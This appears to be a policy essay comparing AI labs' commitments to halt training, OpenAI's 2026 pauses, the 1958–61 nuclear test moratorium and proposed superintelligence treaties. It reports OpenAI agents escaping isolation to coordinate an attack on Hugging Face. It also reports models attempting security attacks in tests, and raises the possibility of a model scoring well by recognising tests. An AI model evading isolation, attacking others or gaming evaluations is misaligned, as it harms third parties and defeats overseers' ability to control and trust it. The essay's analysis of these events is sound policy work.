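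The committee's power over releases is more practical. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026, during Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, that the committee had formally asked for two delays and met no resistance, and that its requests for more information had delayed other models. The public does not know which models these were or what worried the committee. Not For Private Gain points out that the committee's members are part-time directors with no known staff of their own, and that every director of the nonprofit except Kolter also sits on the company's board. The memorandum expressly mentions halting releases, but whether the committee could also stop a training run may depend on a contract that OpenAI has not published.

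### The promise made at Seoul

In May 2024, OpenAI and 15 other companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul organized by the South Korean and British governments. Nine of the 16 were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere of Canada, Mistral AI of France, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, Naver and Samsung of South Korea, and Zhipu AI of China. Nvidia, Magic and two more Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined later.

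Each signatory agreed to set thresholds beyond which a model's severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately reduced. "In the extreme", the signatories "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if "mitigations cannot be applied to keep risks below the thresholds". The promise covers training as well as release, and companies from rival countries signed the same text.

But each company sets its own thresholds. It should take advice from "trusted actors", including its home government "as appropriate", and explain its choice, though no government can reject the result. A company can keep its promise by choosing a threshold it does not expect to reach. The commitments also do not limit the total risk from all the companies. Suppose 20 signatories each keep their models' chance of causing a catastrophe to one in 10,000 a year. If the risks are independent, the combined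 chance is about one in 500 a year, even though every company has stayed within its limit.

The commitments also place the burden of proof inconsistently. Companies agreed to continue developing and deploying a model only if they judge that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold, which amounts to halting until they are satisfied that the model is safe. But their absolute promise not to build a model applies only when mitigations "cannot" work, and a company doesn't have to concede that while it is still trying new safeguards.

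The commitments are voluntary and include no inspections or penalties. In practice, they mainly committed each company to publishing a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025.

### Halting training and halting release

The frameworks that followed differ most in what they require before release. A company that stops only the release of a dangerous model can keep training it and using it internally. Stopping release alone therefore offers no protection if the model itself is the danger or if someone steals it.

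OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels of capability, "High" and "Critical", for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI must secure a High model during development and have adequate safeguards in place before releasing it. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified the safeguards and security controls for that level. In cybersecurity, for example, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. For self-improvement, one test is whether AI has made a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustained that pace for several months. That is a much higher bar than the doubling in Anthropic's research threshold.

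Under the halt clause alone, the halt ends once OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, even if it has not yet implemented them. But a separate rule requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk while development continues. An internal group advises on whether the safeguards meet that standard, OpenAI's leadership decides, and the Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision.

Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, was firmer about training than the February 2025 version. Under the first, Google would put deployment or development on hold, or add other protections, if a model reached a warning threshold before safeguards were ready. Under the second, Google's response "may" involve a hold. The rule for release is stricter, since an internal body must first approve a safety case for each critical capability. In September 2025 Google extended such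 reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could accelerate AI research.

Meta's February 2025 Frontier AI Framework has the clearest rule for training. If a model would uniquely enable a catastrophic attack and Meta cannot reduce the risk enough for the planned use, Meta stops development. If the model would significantly help with such an attack but not make it possible, Meta does not release it. But the framework covers only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, so evidence that a model was dangerously misaligned would not by itself trigger either rule.

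Zhipu AI, the only Chinese company among the original signatories, did not publish a framework by the Paris deadline. The nearest Chinese equivalent came in July 2025 from Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute that did not sign at Seoul, and the consultancy Concordia AI. They proposed suspending the development or deployment of any model that crosses a "red line". Their proposal is a recommendation to developers and does not bind Zhipu.

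| Company and version | When training stops | When release stops | Allowance for rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | At Critical capability, until OpenAI specifies adequate safeguards | At High capability, without adequate safeguards | May loosen safeguards if a rival's are weaker, under conditions |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | A hold is optional | Without an approved safety case for a critical capability | May depend on whether others adopt similar rules |
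| Meta, February 2025 | When a model uniquely enables a catastrophe that Meta cannot prevent | When a model significantly helps with a catastrophic attack | A model must add to what is already possible |
| Zhipu AI | No framework by the deadline | No framework by the deadline | None stated |

OpenAI's allowance for loosening its safeguards in response to rivals is narrower than the escape clause Anthropic wrote in 2024. OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that another developer has developed or released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It must then judge that loosening its own would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and remain more protective than the rival. Unlike Anthropic's clause, OpenAI's does not apply when a rival is merely on track to develop such a system.

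OpenAI's commitment to halt training is not in the framework that now has legal force in California. Under the state's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, companies that break their own published frameworks face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to meet that law and European rules, and kept the Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond legal requirements. Not For Private Gain found that the new framework leaves out the duty to stop development at Critical capability. The new framework also applies mainly to models used outside the company.

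### OpenAI's pauses in the summer of 2026

OpenAI appears to be the only one of these companies to have reported halting training. It did so after its AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. Amodei later cited the incident as a warning. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had found a way to communicate, and around 700 joined the attack. Not For Private Gain describes how OpenAI missed chances to stop them. On June 27, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to a test but advised that stopping it "was not required". When agents crashed an internal server on July 4, the company patched it and resumed testing three days later.

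After the attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model learns from scored attempts. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, added that the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold until it had "more evidence of alignment". That condition makes the pause unusually close to a promise to stop work if alignment cannot be shown. But the Preparedness Framework had not required the pause, because its written halt applied only at the Critical level, and OpenAI had not given that rating to any of the models involved in this incident, the most serious so far.

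Another set of pauses did come from the framework. On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra, an unreleased model that had played no part in the attack. OpenAI paused the work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules and let the rest continue. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no leading laboratory had previously committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber concerns. OpenAI acted before it had established that the model was dangerous, as Anthropic had done with its biological safeguards in 2025.

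Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on how strictly one reads it. The framework calls for a halt to further development, but OpenAI stopped only part of its development work. The company could answer that it specified the safeguards the framework demands when it listed new security controls. Not For Private Gain objects that OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but instead worked out the safeguards when it already needed them. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company restarted its large training run on August 28. Four days later it confirmed that Astra was Critical and judged its safeguards good enough for release.

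OpenAI reported that the pauses caused expensive delays to its research, and Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) put the added computing at an average of 20 percent for parts of training. But OpenAI had not said in advance how much evidence of alignment it would need to resume, and it decided for itself when it had enough. It built tests that tempted models to attack security systems instead of doing their assigned task. Its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried this in 56 percent of one set of tests, while Astra never did, according to OpenAI. This is a large improvement if Astra behaves the same way outside tests, but a model that recognized the tests could also score zero.

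Some of OpenAI's new rules put the burden of proof on those who say an activity is safe. When its monitoring raises a top-priority alert about a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show conclusively that it is a false alarm, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot. On September 28, OpenAI went further in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a leading model. It called full safety cases an aspiration and was still writing the rules. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or reaching the framework's critical thresholds.

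## The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

From November 1958 to August 1961, the United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union halted nuclear testing without a treaty, inspectors or an agreed penalty. Each government made its promise depend on what the others did, and had to decide whether to keep up the halt while the others might be preparing to end it. OpenAI, by contrast, decided by itself when to pause and resume its training runs.

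### A chain of conditional promises

On March 31, 1958, the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing and called on the United States and Britain to follow, reserving the right to resume if they did not. It had just finished a long series of tests, while the Americans were about to start one. President Eisenhower went ahead with the American series, but he invited the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, to send scientists to Geneva to study whether anyone could check compliance with a ban.

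The scientists finished their report in August. According to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), its main finding was that a network of 170 control posts could detect explosions in the atmosphere down to one kiloton (the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT) and 90 percent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. The next day, in his *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts*, Eisenhower (1958) welcomed the conclusion that supervising a ban was technically possible. He offered to suspend American tests for a year from October 31 if the other two governments did the same, and to extend the suspension if they set up an inspection system and made progress on other arms control.

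Because the halt had a starting date, the nuclear powers hurried to test before it. The Department of Energy's *Battlefield of the Cold War*, a history of the Nevada test site, counts 37 tests there in the last 50 days, with as many as four in one day. On the final evening, a bomb hung from a balloon while the crew waited for weather that would not carry a damaging shock wave to Las Vegas. They cancelled the test at midnight. The Soviet Union, which had resumed testing in September, continued past the deadline, with tests on November 1 and 3.

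In *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons*, Eisenhower declared that the late Soviet tests released the United States from its offer, but that the country would continue the suspension "for the time being". The Soviet Union may not have broken a promise. The foreword to Ogle's *An Account of the Return to Nuclear Weapons Testing* (1985) notes that Khrushchev had accepted the date for negotiations but not the moratorium.

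Eisenhower later extended the suspension to the end of 1959. The State Department's *Memorandum of Meeting*, published in *Foreign Relations of the United States*, records his officials' discussion of what to do next. Allen Dulles, director of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), reported no evidence of secret Soviet tests. Secretary of State Christian Herter wanted to continue the suspension from week to week without committing to a date. Vice President Richard Nixon worried that this would turn into an indefinite moratorium, since a summit or state visit would always make it awkward to resume testing. On December 29, in *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium*, Eisenhower (1959) declared the United States free to test again but promised to announce any resumption in advance. Five days later, according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, Khrushchev pledged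 that the Soviet Union would not test unless the Western nations did.

From January 1960, the United States had promised only to give warning before it resumed testing, and the Soviet promise depended on a condition that nobody had defined. France exploded its first bomb in the Algerian Sahara on February 13. It was a Western nation, but it had never joined the halt, and it could hardly be said to have resumed testing when it had never tested before. The Soviet Union did not respond by testing. After the fourth French test, in April 1961, the Soviet negotiator at Geneva warned that further French tests "may compel it to resume". The vague condition gave the Soviet government an excuse to resume whenever it chose.

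### How the halt ended

The Soviet Union announced on August 30, 1961 that it would resume nuclear testing, and exploded the first bomb on September 1. It conducted 45 to 50 tests in about two months. The United States resumed testing underground on September 15. President Kennedy wanted his first test to be larger than the first Soviet one, which American analysts put at 100 to 150 kilotons, but the bomb that was ready yielded 2.6 kilotons.

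The State Department's *Special National Intelligence Estimate, SNIE 11–11–61* (1961), which American intelligence agencies completed a week after the first Soviet explosion, points to the Soviet military's wish to develop missile defenses and to the crisis over West Berlin as reasons for resuming tests, so French testing was probably not the main reason. It adds that Soviet leaders had probably expected the United States to resume first and take the blame. That expectation was reasonable, since Americans had favored resuming by more than two to one in a July Gallup poll, and in early August Kennedy, who was waiting mainly because of world opinion, told his advisers that "we should clearly resume testing fairly soon".

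The halt delayed many tests, which the two sides then rushed to carry out. Burr and Montford count more than 200 tests in 1961 and 1962. The three powers together had conducted 231 atmospheric tests in the six years from 1953 to 1958.

### Preparing while the talks went on

The three governments' promises covered explosions but not preparations for them. According to the September estimate, Soviet crews had been readying test sites "for many months" before their government decided to test, probably in late July. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1961) records that Herbert Scoville of the CIA told senior officials in November that the Soviet Union had probably been arranging the logistics since the spring and had worked hard on new designs since 1958. These are American estimates, but a country could hardly carry out nearly 50 tests in two months without long preparation.

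American preparations are better documented. The Atomic Energy Commission, which built the weapons, tried to keep the Nevada site ready to test within 90 days. William Ogle, who led the testing division at Los Alamos, writes that contractors built eight to ten underground sites during the halt "under the guise of readiness, Vela Uniform, or weapons effects". Vela Uniform was a research program on detecting underground explosions, so work meant to help verify a ban also helped the United States prepare to test. In the spring of 1961 Austin Betts, the general in charge, wanted these activities kept quiet because disclosure might suggest that the Americans were not negotiating in good faith.

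The United States also decided for itself what counted as a test. Starting in 1960, Los Alamos set off 35 very small experiments to check whether certain bombs could explode by accident. The largest released as much nuclear energy as four-tenths of a pound of explosive. Eisenhower had ruled that such an experiment was "not a nuclear weapon test". The State Department's document list *August 1961* shows that three weeks before the halt ended, Kennedy approved laboratory experiments of up to one ton, 5,000 times the energy of the largest Los Alamos experiment.

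The Americans had let their ability to test in the atmosphere decay. They had largely dismantled their Pacific site, and in June 1961 they disbanded the organization that ran overseas tests. They did not test in the atmosphere again until late April 1962, almost eight months after the Soviet Union did. Kennedy complained that the Soviet Union had prepared to test during the negotiations, although his own government had also done so, less thoroughly.

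Glenn Seaborg, then chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, told the November meeting that he worried most that the Soviet Union would sign a treaty and use the treaty's first few years to prepare another test series. Kennedy's national security adviser asked whether a clause could prevent this, and nobody could think of one. Yet the moratorium did slow weapons research. A week later Seaborg wrote to Kennedy that the laboratories had got about as much as they could from the results of their 1958 tests. They could extend old designs by calculation, but in most areas they needed new explosions to make substantial progress.

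### Explosions and earthquakes

Negotiators had spent those three years arguing mainly about small underground tests. Seismographs can record an underground explosion from far away, but they also record earthquakes. Weaker earthquakes are more common and harder to tell from a bomb. An inspector could determine whether a tremor was a test by visiting the site, if the host country allowed it.

In 1960 the United States proposed to ban underground tests that produced a seismic magnitude of at least 4.75, equivalent to about 20 kilotons. It wanted to inspect a fifth of the unidentified tremors above this limit, or about 20 a year. The Soviet Union offered three inspections. Suppose that a government hides five tests among 100 unidentified tremors, and that inspectors choose sites at random and recognize every test site they visit. The chance that they catch at least one test is

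1 − (80 × 79 × 78 × 77 × 76) / (100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) ≈ 68 percent

with 20 visits, and about 14 percent with three. Inspectors would not always have recognized a test site, and Harold Brown, a scientific adviser to the American delegation, thought that they would rarely succeed. On the other hand, tips from spies could have told them where to look.

The result also depends on the number of earthquakes. In 1959 Eisenhower's science adviser told him that the Soviet Union had about 1,715 tremors a year as strong as a half-kiloton explosion. With that many tremors, twenty random visits would catch one of five hidden tests only about 6 percent of the time. Eisenhower concluded that controlling underground tests appeared impossible. But the figure rested on Air Force estimates of small Soviet earthquakes that were much too high, as Soviet scientists had correctly said. The Air Force's work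 was so secret that the error took several years to find. Anthropic's redactions of METR's evidence create a similar risk that errors will go unnoticed.

A cheater might also muffle an explosion. The physicist Albert Latter calculated that a bomb set off in a large enough cavity would shake the surrounding rock far less, so that a 100-kiloton explosion could look like one of half a kiloton. For a 10-kiloton bomb, the cavity would need a volume of about a million cubic meters, or a cube 100 meters on each side. Some officials doubted that anyone would dig such a hole, but they could not rule it out.

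Herter was willing to accept an imperfect system, because a government that might be caught would hesitate to cheat, but conservative senators wanted certainty. The Soviet objection to inspectors also had less to do with statistics than with what the inspectors might learn. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that they "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". By early 1963 the Americans were asking for eight to ten inspections and Kennedy had authorized his negotiator to accept five, but the Soviet Union would not go above three.

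### What the 1963 treaty left out

The LBJ Library's *Comprehensive Test Ban* (2025), an official American history, attributes the failure to ban all tests in 1963 to this disagreement over verification. The three governments instead banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in outer space, which each believed it could monitor without entering the others' territory. They signed the treaty in Moscow on August 5. It allowed underground tests as long as no radioactive debris crossed the testing country's borders.

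The three governments could also have banned large underground tests, which seismographs could identify. They chose the simpler rule of allowing all underground tests, which also suited their weapons laboratories. By 1992, 713 more tests had taken place at the Nevada site, some larger than any held there in the open air. Two former American officials later wrote that the treaty had made unrestricted weapons development "politically respectable". It did end most fallout from the three countries' tests, and fallout was what had alarmed the public. Debris from both superpowers' tests still sometimes crossed their borders, and the National Security Archive's *The Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2013) describes a "gentlemen's agreement" to keep their disputes about it quiet.

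The treaty has no end date. Under Article IV, a party may withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject "have jeopardized the supreme interests of its country". No court or other party can overrule that decision. Three months is much longer than the two days' notice the Soviet Union gave in 1961, but less than half the time the United States then needed to return to atmospheric testing. Kennedy's government therefore committed to staying ready to resume the banned tests, in order to win support for the treaty at home.

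### Bombs and training runs

A nuclear test is over in an instant, but distant instruments can detect the energy that makes the bomb a weapon. Training a large AI model takes weeks or months and sends out no comparable signal. Satellite images can show a large data center, its cooling equipment and its power supply, but not whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Reinforcement learning makes the two even harder to tell apart, because this kind of training also consists largely of producing answers. As with seismic signals that could come from either an earthquake or a nuclear test, someone would have to inspect the site. A developer could make inspection harder by dividing the work among many smaller data centers.

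Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, is fairly optimistic about such inspections. Nearly all countries have agreed to disclose where their nuclear energy facilities are, and the United States and the Soviet Union even disclosed their missile bases. Baker argues that governments could also inspect AI chips if engineers first found ways to check them without exposing secrets and governments started with a limited system they could expand. The strongest nuclear verification systems have had no known major failures, though undetected violations would not appear in that record. Baker's argument also covers only training runs that use thousands of specialized chips, and most AI research takes place outside such runs.

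That research would make a halt on large training runs weaker over time. Five kilotons is the same amount of energy in every year, but a given amount of computation produces a better model as algorithms improve. Suppose algorithms improve threefold a year, as in the example in Anthropic's policy. Over 34 months the gain is

3<sup>34/12</sup> ≈ 22,

so a developer could match the largest model from before the halt with about one twenty-second of the computation. Baker notes that a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which special rules apply, would have to fall as algorithms improved. Progress might slow during a halt, since some ideas show their worth only in large runs. But AI researchers would be better off than Seaborg's weapons designers, who had used up their old data, because they could keep running small experiments and use existing models to help with the work.

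A laboratory or a state could meanwhile stockpile most of what it needed for its next large run. It could buy chips and use them to serve customers, secure electricity, collect training data, write tasks and graders for reinforcement learning, and keep its engineers together. If its supply of chips doubled every year, it would have about seven times as many after 34 months. Combined with the factor of 22 from better algorithms, this would make its first run after the halt equivalent to one about 160 times as large as its last run before the halt. Inspectors could limit the growth in chips by counting them, but they would have no comparable way to limit the improvement in algorithms.

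## Proposed treaties that would halt superintelligence

The governments that stopped nuclear testing in 1958 never signed a joint agreement and had no shared rule for ending the halt. Since 2023, researchers have drafted AI agreements intended to provide both. Some would stop work if a test reveals danger, and others would stop it until someone shows how to build superintelligence safely.

### Pausing when a test finds danger

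In *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed that AI companies test their models for dangerous capabilities. A company that found one would pause some of its research and development and notify the other companies, which would pause related work. The companies would study the capability, add safeguards, and resume only after meeting predefined safety thresholds.

Under a policy like Anthropic's, a company that finds a danger pauses and falls behind while its rivals carry on. Coordinated pausing removes most of that disadvantage because the rivals stop too. But the leading company still has the most to lose from a pause, and is also the most likely to be testing the first dangerous model.

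Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme, which differ in what makes companies pause. Companies might pause voluntarily, under public pressure. They might agree with one another in advance on when to pause. They might all use the same auditor and agree to pause if any company's model fails the auditor's tests. Or a law might require them to test their models and pause if they find a danger.

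Antitrust law is a serious obstacle to companies agreeing among themselves to halt, because it restricts agreements between competitors to hold back their products, and a safety motive does not automatically excuse such an agreement. The legal risk is probably greatest when companies bind one another by contract, and smallest when each decides alone or is required by law to halt. Without a government's help, companies may be unable to make an agreement that is both firm and clearly legal.

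Scholefield and colleagues propose a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, under which governments would have to make a developer pause if an AI safety institute judged its model's risk unacceptable. They consider American and Chinese membership essential and would ideally have the treaty cover every model above a compute threshold, whether a company or an army built it. The institutes, which are government bodies that test models, would evaluate each model during development, with access to its inner workings as well as its answers. Private auditors would check the developer's security and risk management, and cloud companies would report how much computation their customers used.

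The proposal is ambiguous about cases where the evidence is inconclusive. The institutes "should be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk", which implies that work stops until they are. But the duty to pause applies only once they determine that the risk is unacceptable. Anthropic's 2025 tests for help with biological weapons did not settle whether the risk was acceptable, so two governments could reach opposite decisions from such results under this treaty.

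Two governments in a treaty to halt superintelligence could not easily check each other's reasoning, because a national AI safety institute may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from its own country. Each government would then have to trust the other's verdict on the other's companies. In early 2025 China had no official institute, though five Chinese organizations together did similar work.

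### Where to set the compute limit

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty lets the institutes set its compute threshold. Scholefield and colleagues found that the thresholds in other proposals differ by a factor of 10,000, from 10<sup>21</sup> operations in Miotti and Wasil's treaty to 10<sup>25</sup> from the campaign group PauseAI. Tolga Bilge, who drafted another treaty, chose 10<sup>23</sup>. Robert Trager and colleagues, who want an international body to certify countries' AI rules, suggested 10<sup>24</sup>.

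The table compares these limits with what a small buyer could do in 2025 with 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 at the time. It also compares the limits with gpt-oss-120b, a model that OpenAI released for anyone to download that year. Training the model took about 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The table also uses that paper's estimate of the chips' speed.

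| Proposed limit (operations) | Proposer | Time to reach it on 16 H100 chips | Computation used for gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>21</sup> | Miotti and Wasil | 18 hours | 5,000 times the limit |
| 10<sup>23</sup> | Bilge | 10 weeks | 50 times the limit |
| 10<sup>24</sup> | Trager and colleagues | 2 years | 5 times the limit |
| 10<sup>25</sup> | PauseAI | 20 years | Half the limit |

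Developers rarely disclose how much computation they used to train their leading models, but the best models of late 2026 almost certainly exceed all four limits. Scholefield and colleagues would require audits above their limit, which a model might pass. Bilge would reserve training above 10<sup>23</sup> for a joint international laboratory and ban it above 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup>, so probably nobody could train a successor to today's best models. Existing laws set higher limits but demand less. The European Union's AI Act puts models above 10<sup>25</sup> in a stricter category, and President Biden's 2023 order required developers to report on models above 10<sup>26</sup>.

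If algorithms improve threefold a year, any such compute limit has to fall by about 9 percent a month to keep covering models with the same abilities. Miotti and Wasil propose that governments review the limit at least once a year. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who study compute thresholds, suggest revising it as often as every couple of months.

### A ban until scientists and the public agree

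The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute launched in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence that would last until scientists broadly agree that developers will do it safely and keep control, and until the public strongly supports it. More than 70,000 people have signed. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists a varied group of first supporters, including neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, and former Trump adviser Steve Bannon. Mowshowitz, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, cites the organizers' own polling, in which 64 percent agreed with the statement and 5 percent supported the status quo.

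Some politicians want to turn the statement into a treaty. In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, Lord Hunt, a former minister, urges the British government to lead the effort. He points out that 98 percent of the world's nations have ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention. He also cites Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said at Davos in 2026 that he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries also paused. Hassabis's support is conditional, and each of his competitors could likewise wait for the others.

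The statement does not specify who would judge whether scientists agree, how many must agree, or how to measure the public's consent. The requirement for public consent also has little to do with alignment, since the public could reject a superintelligence that every scientist considered safe, perhaps because it would take people's jobs. If a treaty left such questions open, as a petition can, its members would have to argue over them when one country wanted to resume development.

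### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of superintelligence, published a draft treaty to show how a ban on it could work. The United States and China would run the treaty through a two-member Executive Council, which could later admit other countries. A technical body would make routine decisions, and either country could veto them.

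The draft limits training runs by size. Nobody may train a model with more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations. For a run between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>, a developer must submit its code and data, use only techniques on an approved list, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs need no permission. People may keep using existing models but may not train them further with more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations. In mid-2025, 50 to 100 models already exceeded the main limit, and no treaty could recall the many that developers had released publicly.

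The draft also reverses the usual burden of proof. If a developer breaks the limits without authorization, the parties must assume that it is trying to build superintelligence.

Scher and colleagues want the halt to begin before anyone trains a model that is dangerous or can substantially automate AI research, because governments would otherwise have to control how people run such models as well as how they train new ones. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that models that can substantially automate AI research are near or already exist. A treaty signed now would therefore probably need intrusive controls on the use of AI, but the 2025 draft concentrates on training.

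Limits on training would not last long without limits on research. If the computation needed for a given ability keeps falling threefold a year, it falls a hundredfold in

ln 100 / ln 3 ≈ 4.2 years.

A model that takes 10<sup>24</sup> operations today would then take 10<sup>22</sup>. Sixteen H100 chips can do that in about a week, and the draft lets anyone own that many without declaring them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) calls the point at which a policy stops working this way its "enforcement breaking point". Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress.

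The draft therefore restricts research that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, allow training outside monitored sites, or improve AI chips. Nobody could fund, teach or publish the prohibited part of this work. Research on specific uses, such as medical diagnosis, could continue. If the restrictions halved the pace of progress, the hundredfold fall would take about eight years instead of four.

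Restrictions on capability research could also slow alignment research, because the two overlap. The technical body could grant exceptions for safety evaluations and other work it considered safe, but either government could veto any exception.

### Checking chips and researchers

The draft would give each country 120 days to bring every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips into declared facilities, where inspectors could monitor it. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably find sites with about 10,000 chips, are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. New chips are easier to track because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print their finest patterns.

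Inspectors would then have to determine what the declared chips were being used for. With the algorithms of 2025, training required much faster connections between chips than answering users' questions did, so slow cables could prevent training while still allowing the chips to answer questions. This method is less reliable for preventing reinforcement learning. Monitoring devices inside the chips might eventually replace inspectors, but Scher and colleagues expect it would take another two to five years to develop devices secure enough to resist tampering by a capable government.

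Forbidden research is harder to detect, because a few researchers with ordinary computers might make an important discovery. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff and that only a few hundred people are critical to the most advanced work. Under the draft, American and Chinese officials could interview such researchers, track where they work and place auditors inside high-risk organizations. Whistleblowers and their families could claim asylum abroad. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) builds on the draft and catalogs 28 mechanisms for checking compliance, but does not cover which research to restrict.

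A government that suspected another of cheating could request a challenge inspection, and inspectors would have to get access within 24 hours of its approval. The draft allows up to 20 such inspections a year in each country, about as many as the United States sought in the test-ban talks of 1960. But the Executive Council must approve each one by consensus, so the United States and China could each block an inspection of its own territory. A refusal would arouse suspicion, and both governments would keep spying on each other, but the veto is still a serious weakness in a treaty meant mainly to reassure those two countries.

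Even a pause that both sides honor may become less stable over time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) examines a proposed timetable, "Plan A", in which the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029, pause at the level of top human experts in 2035 and restart in 2040. If chip production continues during the pause, a government that cheats has more computing power each year and needs less time to get ahead, so inspectors have less time to catch it. Partly for this reason, Scher and colleagues would let the Executive Council cap annual chip production.

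### How a halt would end

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest in their commentary that the parties might lift the restrictions once alignment researchers had a record of solving problems over several years and agreed that their methods would work on superintelligence. The parties might also require strong controls on misuse and a single, internationally monitored project to continue the work. But the draft's articles don't include these conditions and leave any change to the Executive Council.

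Older treaties offer little guidance on when to lift a halt. Finke surveyed agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, missile defense, the climate and the ozone layer, and found none with a condition that would end the whole treaty once it had achieved its purpose. Most instead specify how a dissatisfied country can leave. Because members of an AI agreement would forgo large benefits, Finke looks for conditions that would allow them to raise the compute limit step by step.

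Finke judges such conditions by four criteria, which he ranks in the order given here. The first is accuracy, which means that the condition holds only when the risk really has fallen, even if companies try to satisfy it on paper or opponents try to prevent it from being satisfied. The second is sovereignty, which means that governments keep a plausible way out if they change their minds. The third is verifiability, which means that everyone can tell whether the condition holds. The fourth is precedent in earlier treaties. His ratings of the main options follow.

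| Condition for relaxing the limit | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed period passes | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Extraordinary events justify withdrawal | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents occur | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
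| Safety research and society's defenses have progressed enough | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

The more accurately a condition for ending a halt tracks safety, the harder it usually is to verify. Anyone can check whether five years have passed, but the passage of time is not evidence that a superintelligence would be safe. Progress in alignment matters far more and is much harder to measure. A count of incidents falls in between, but someone who wanted to prolong the halt could cause incidents deliberately, and a clean record with today's models would be weak evidence about stronger ones.

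Finke's example of a possible safety test shows how a precise condition can still mislead. Testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make a protected model produce harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developer opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A treaty that relaxed its limits after the first result would have relaxed them too early.

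Finke proposes postponing the choice. The agreement would run for five years, during which a new organization would propose conditions covering loss of control, catastrophic misuse and severe harm to society. If the members had not accepted any conditions by then, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. Finke adapts this from the 1985 Vienna Convention, in which governments agreed to study the ozone layer before they agreed on how to protect it. His agreement would restrict AI from the start, because AI changes much faster than the ozone layer.

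Finke acknowledges that the compute limit alone would not halt progress during those five years. If methods improved threefold each year, a given amount of computation would achieve as much by the end as 3<sup>5</sup> = 243 times that amount would have at the start. Companies that expected the agreement to lapse could also use the time to prepare for rapid development afterward, as the nuclear powers used their moratorium to prepare for tests.

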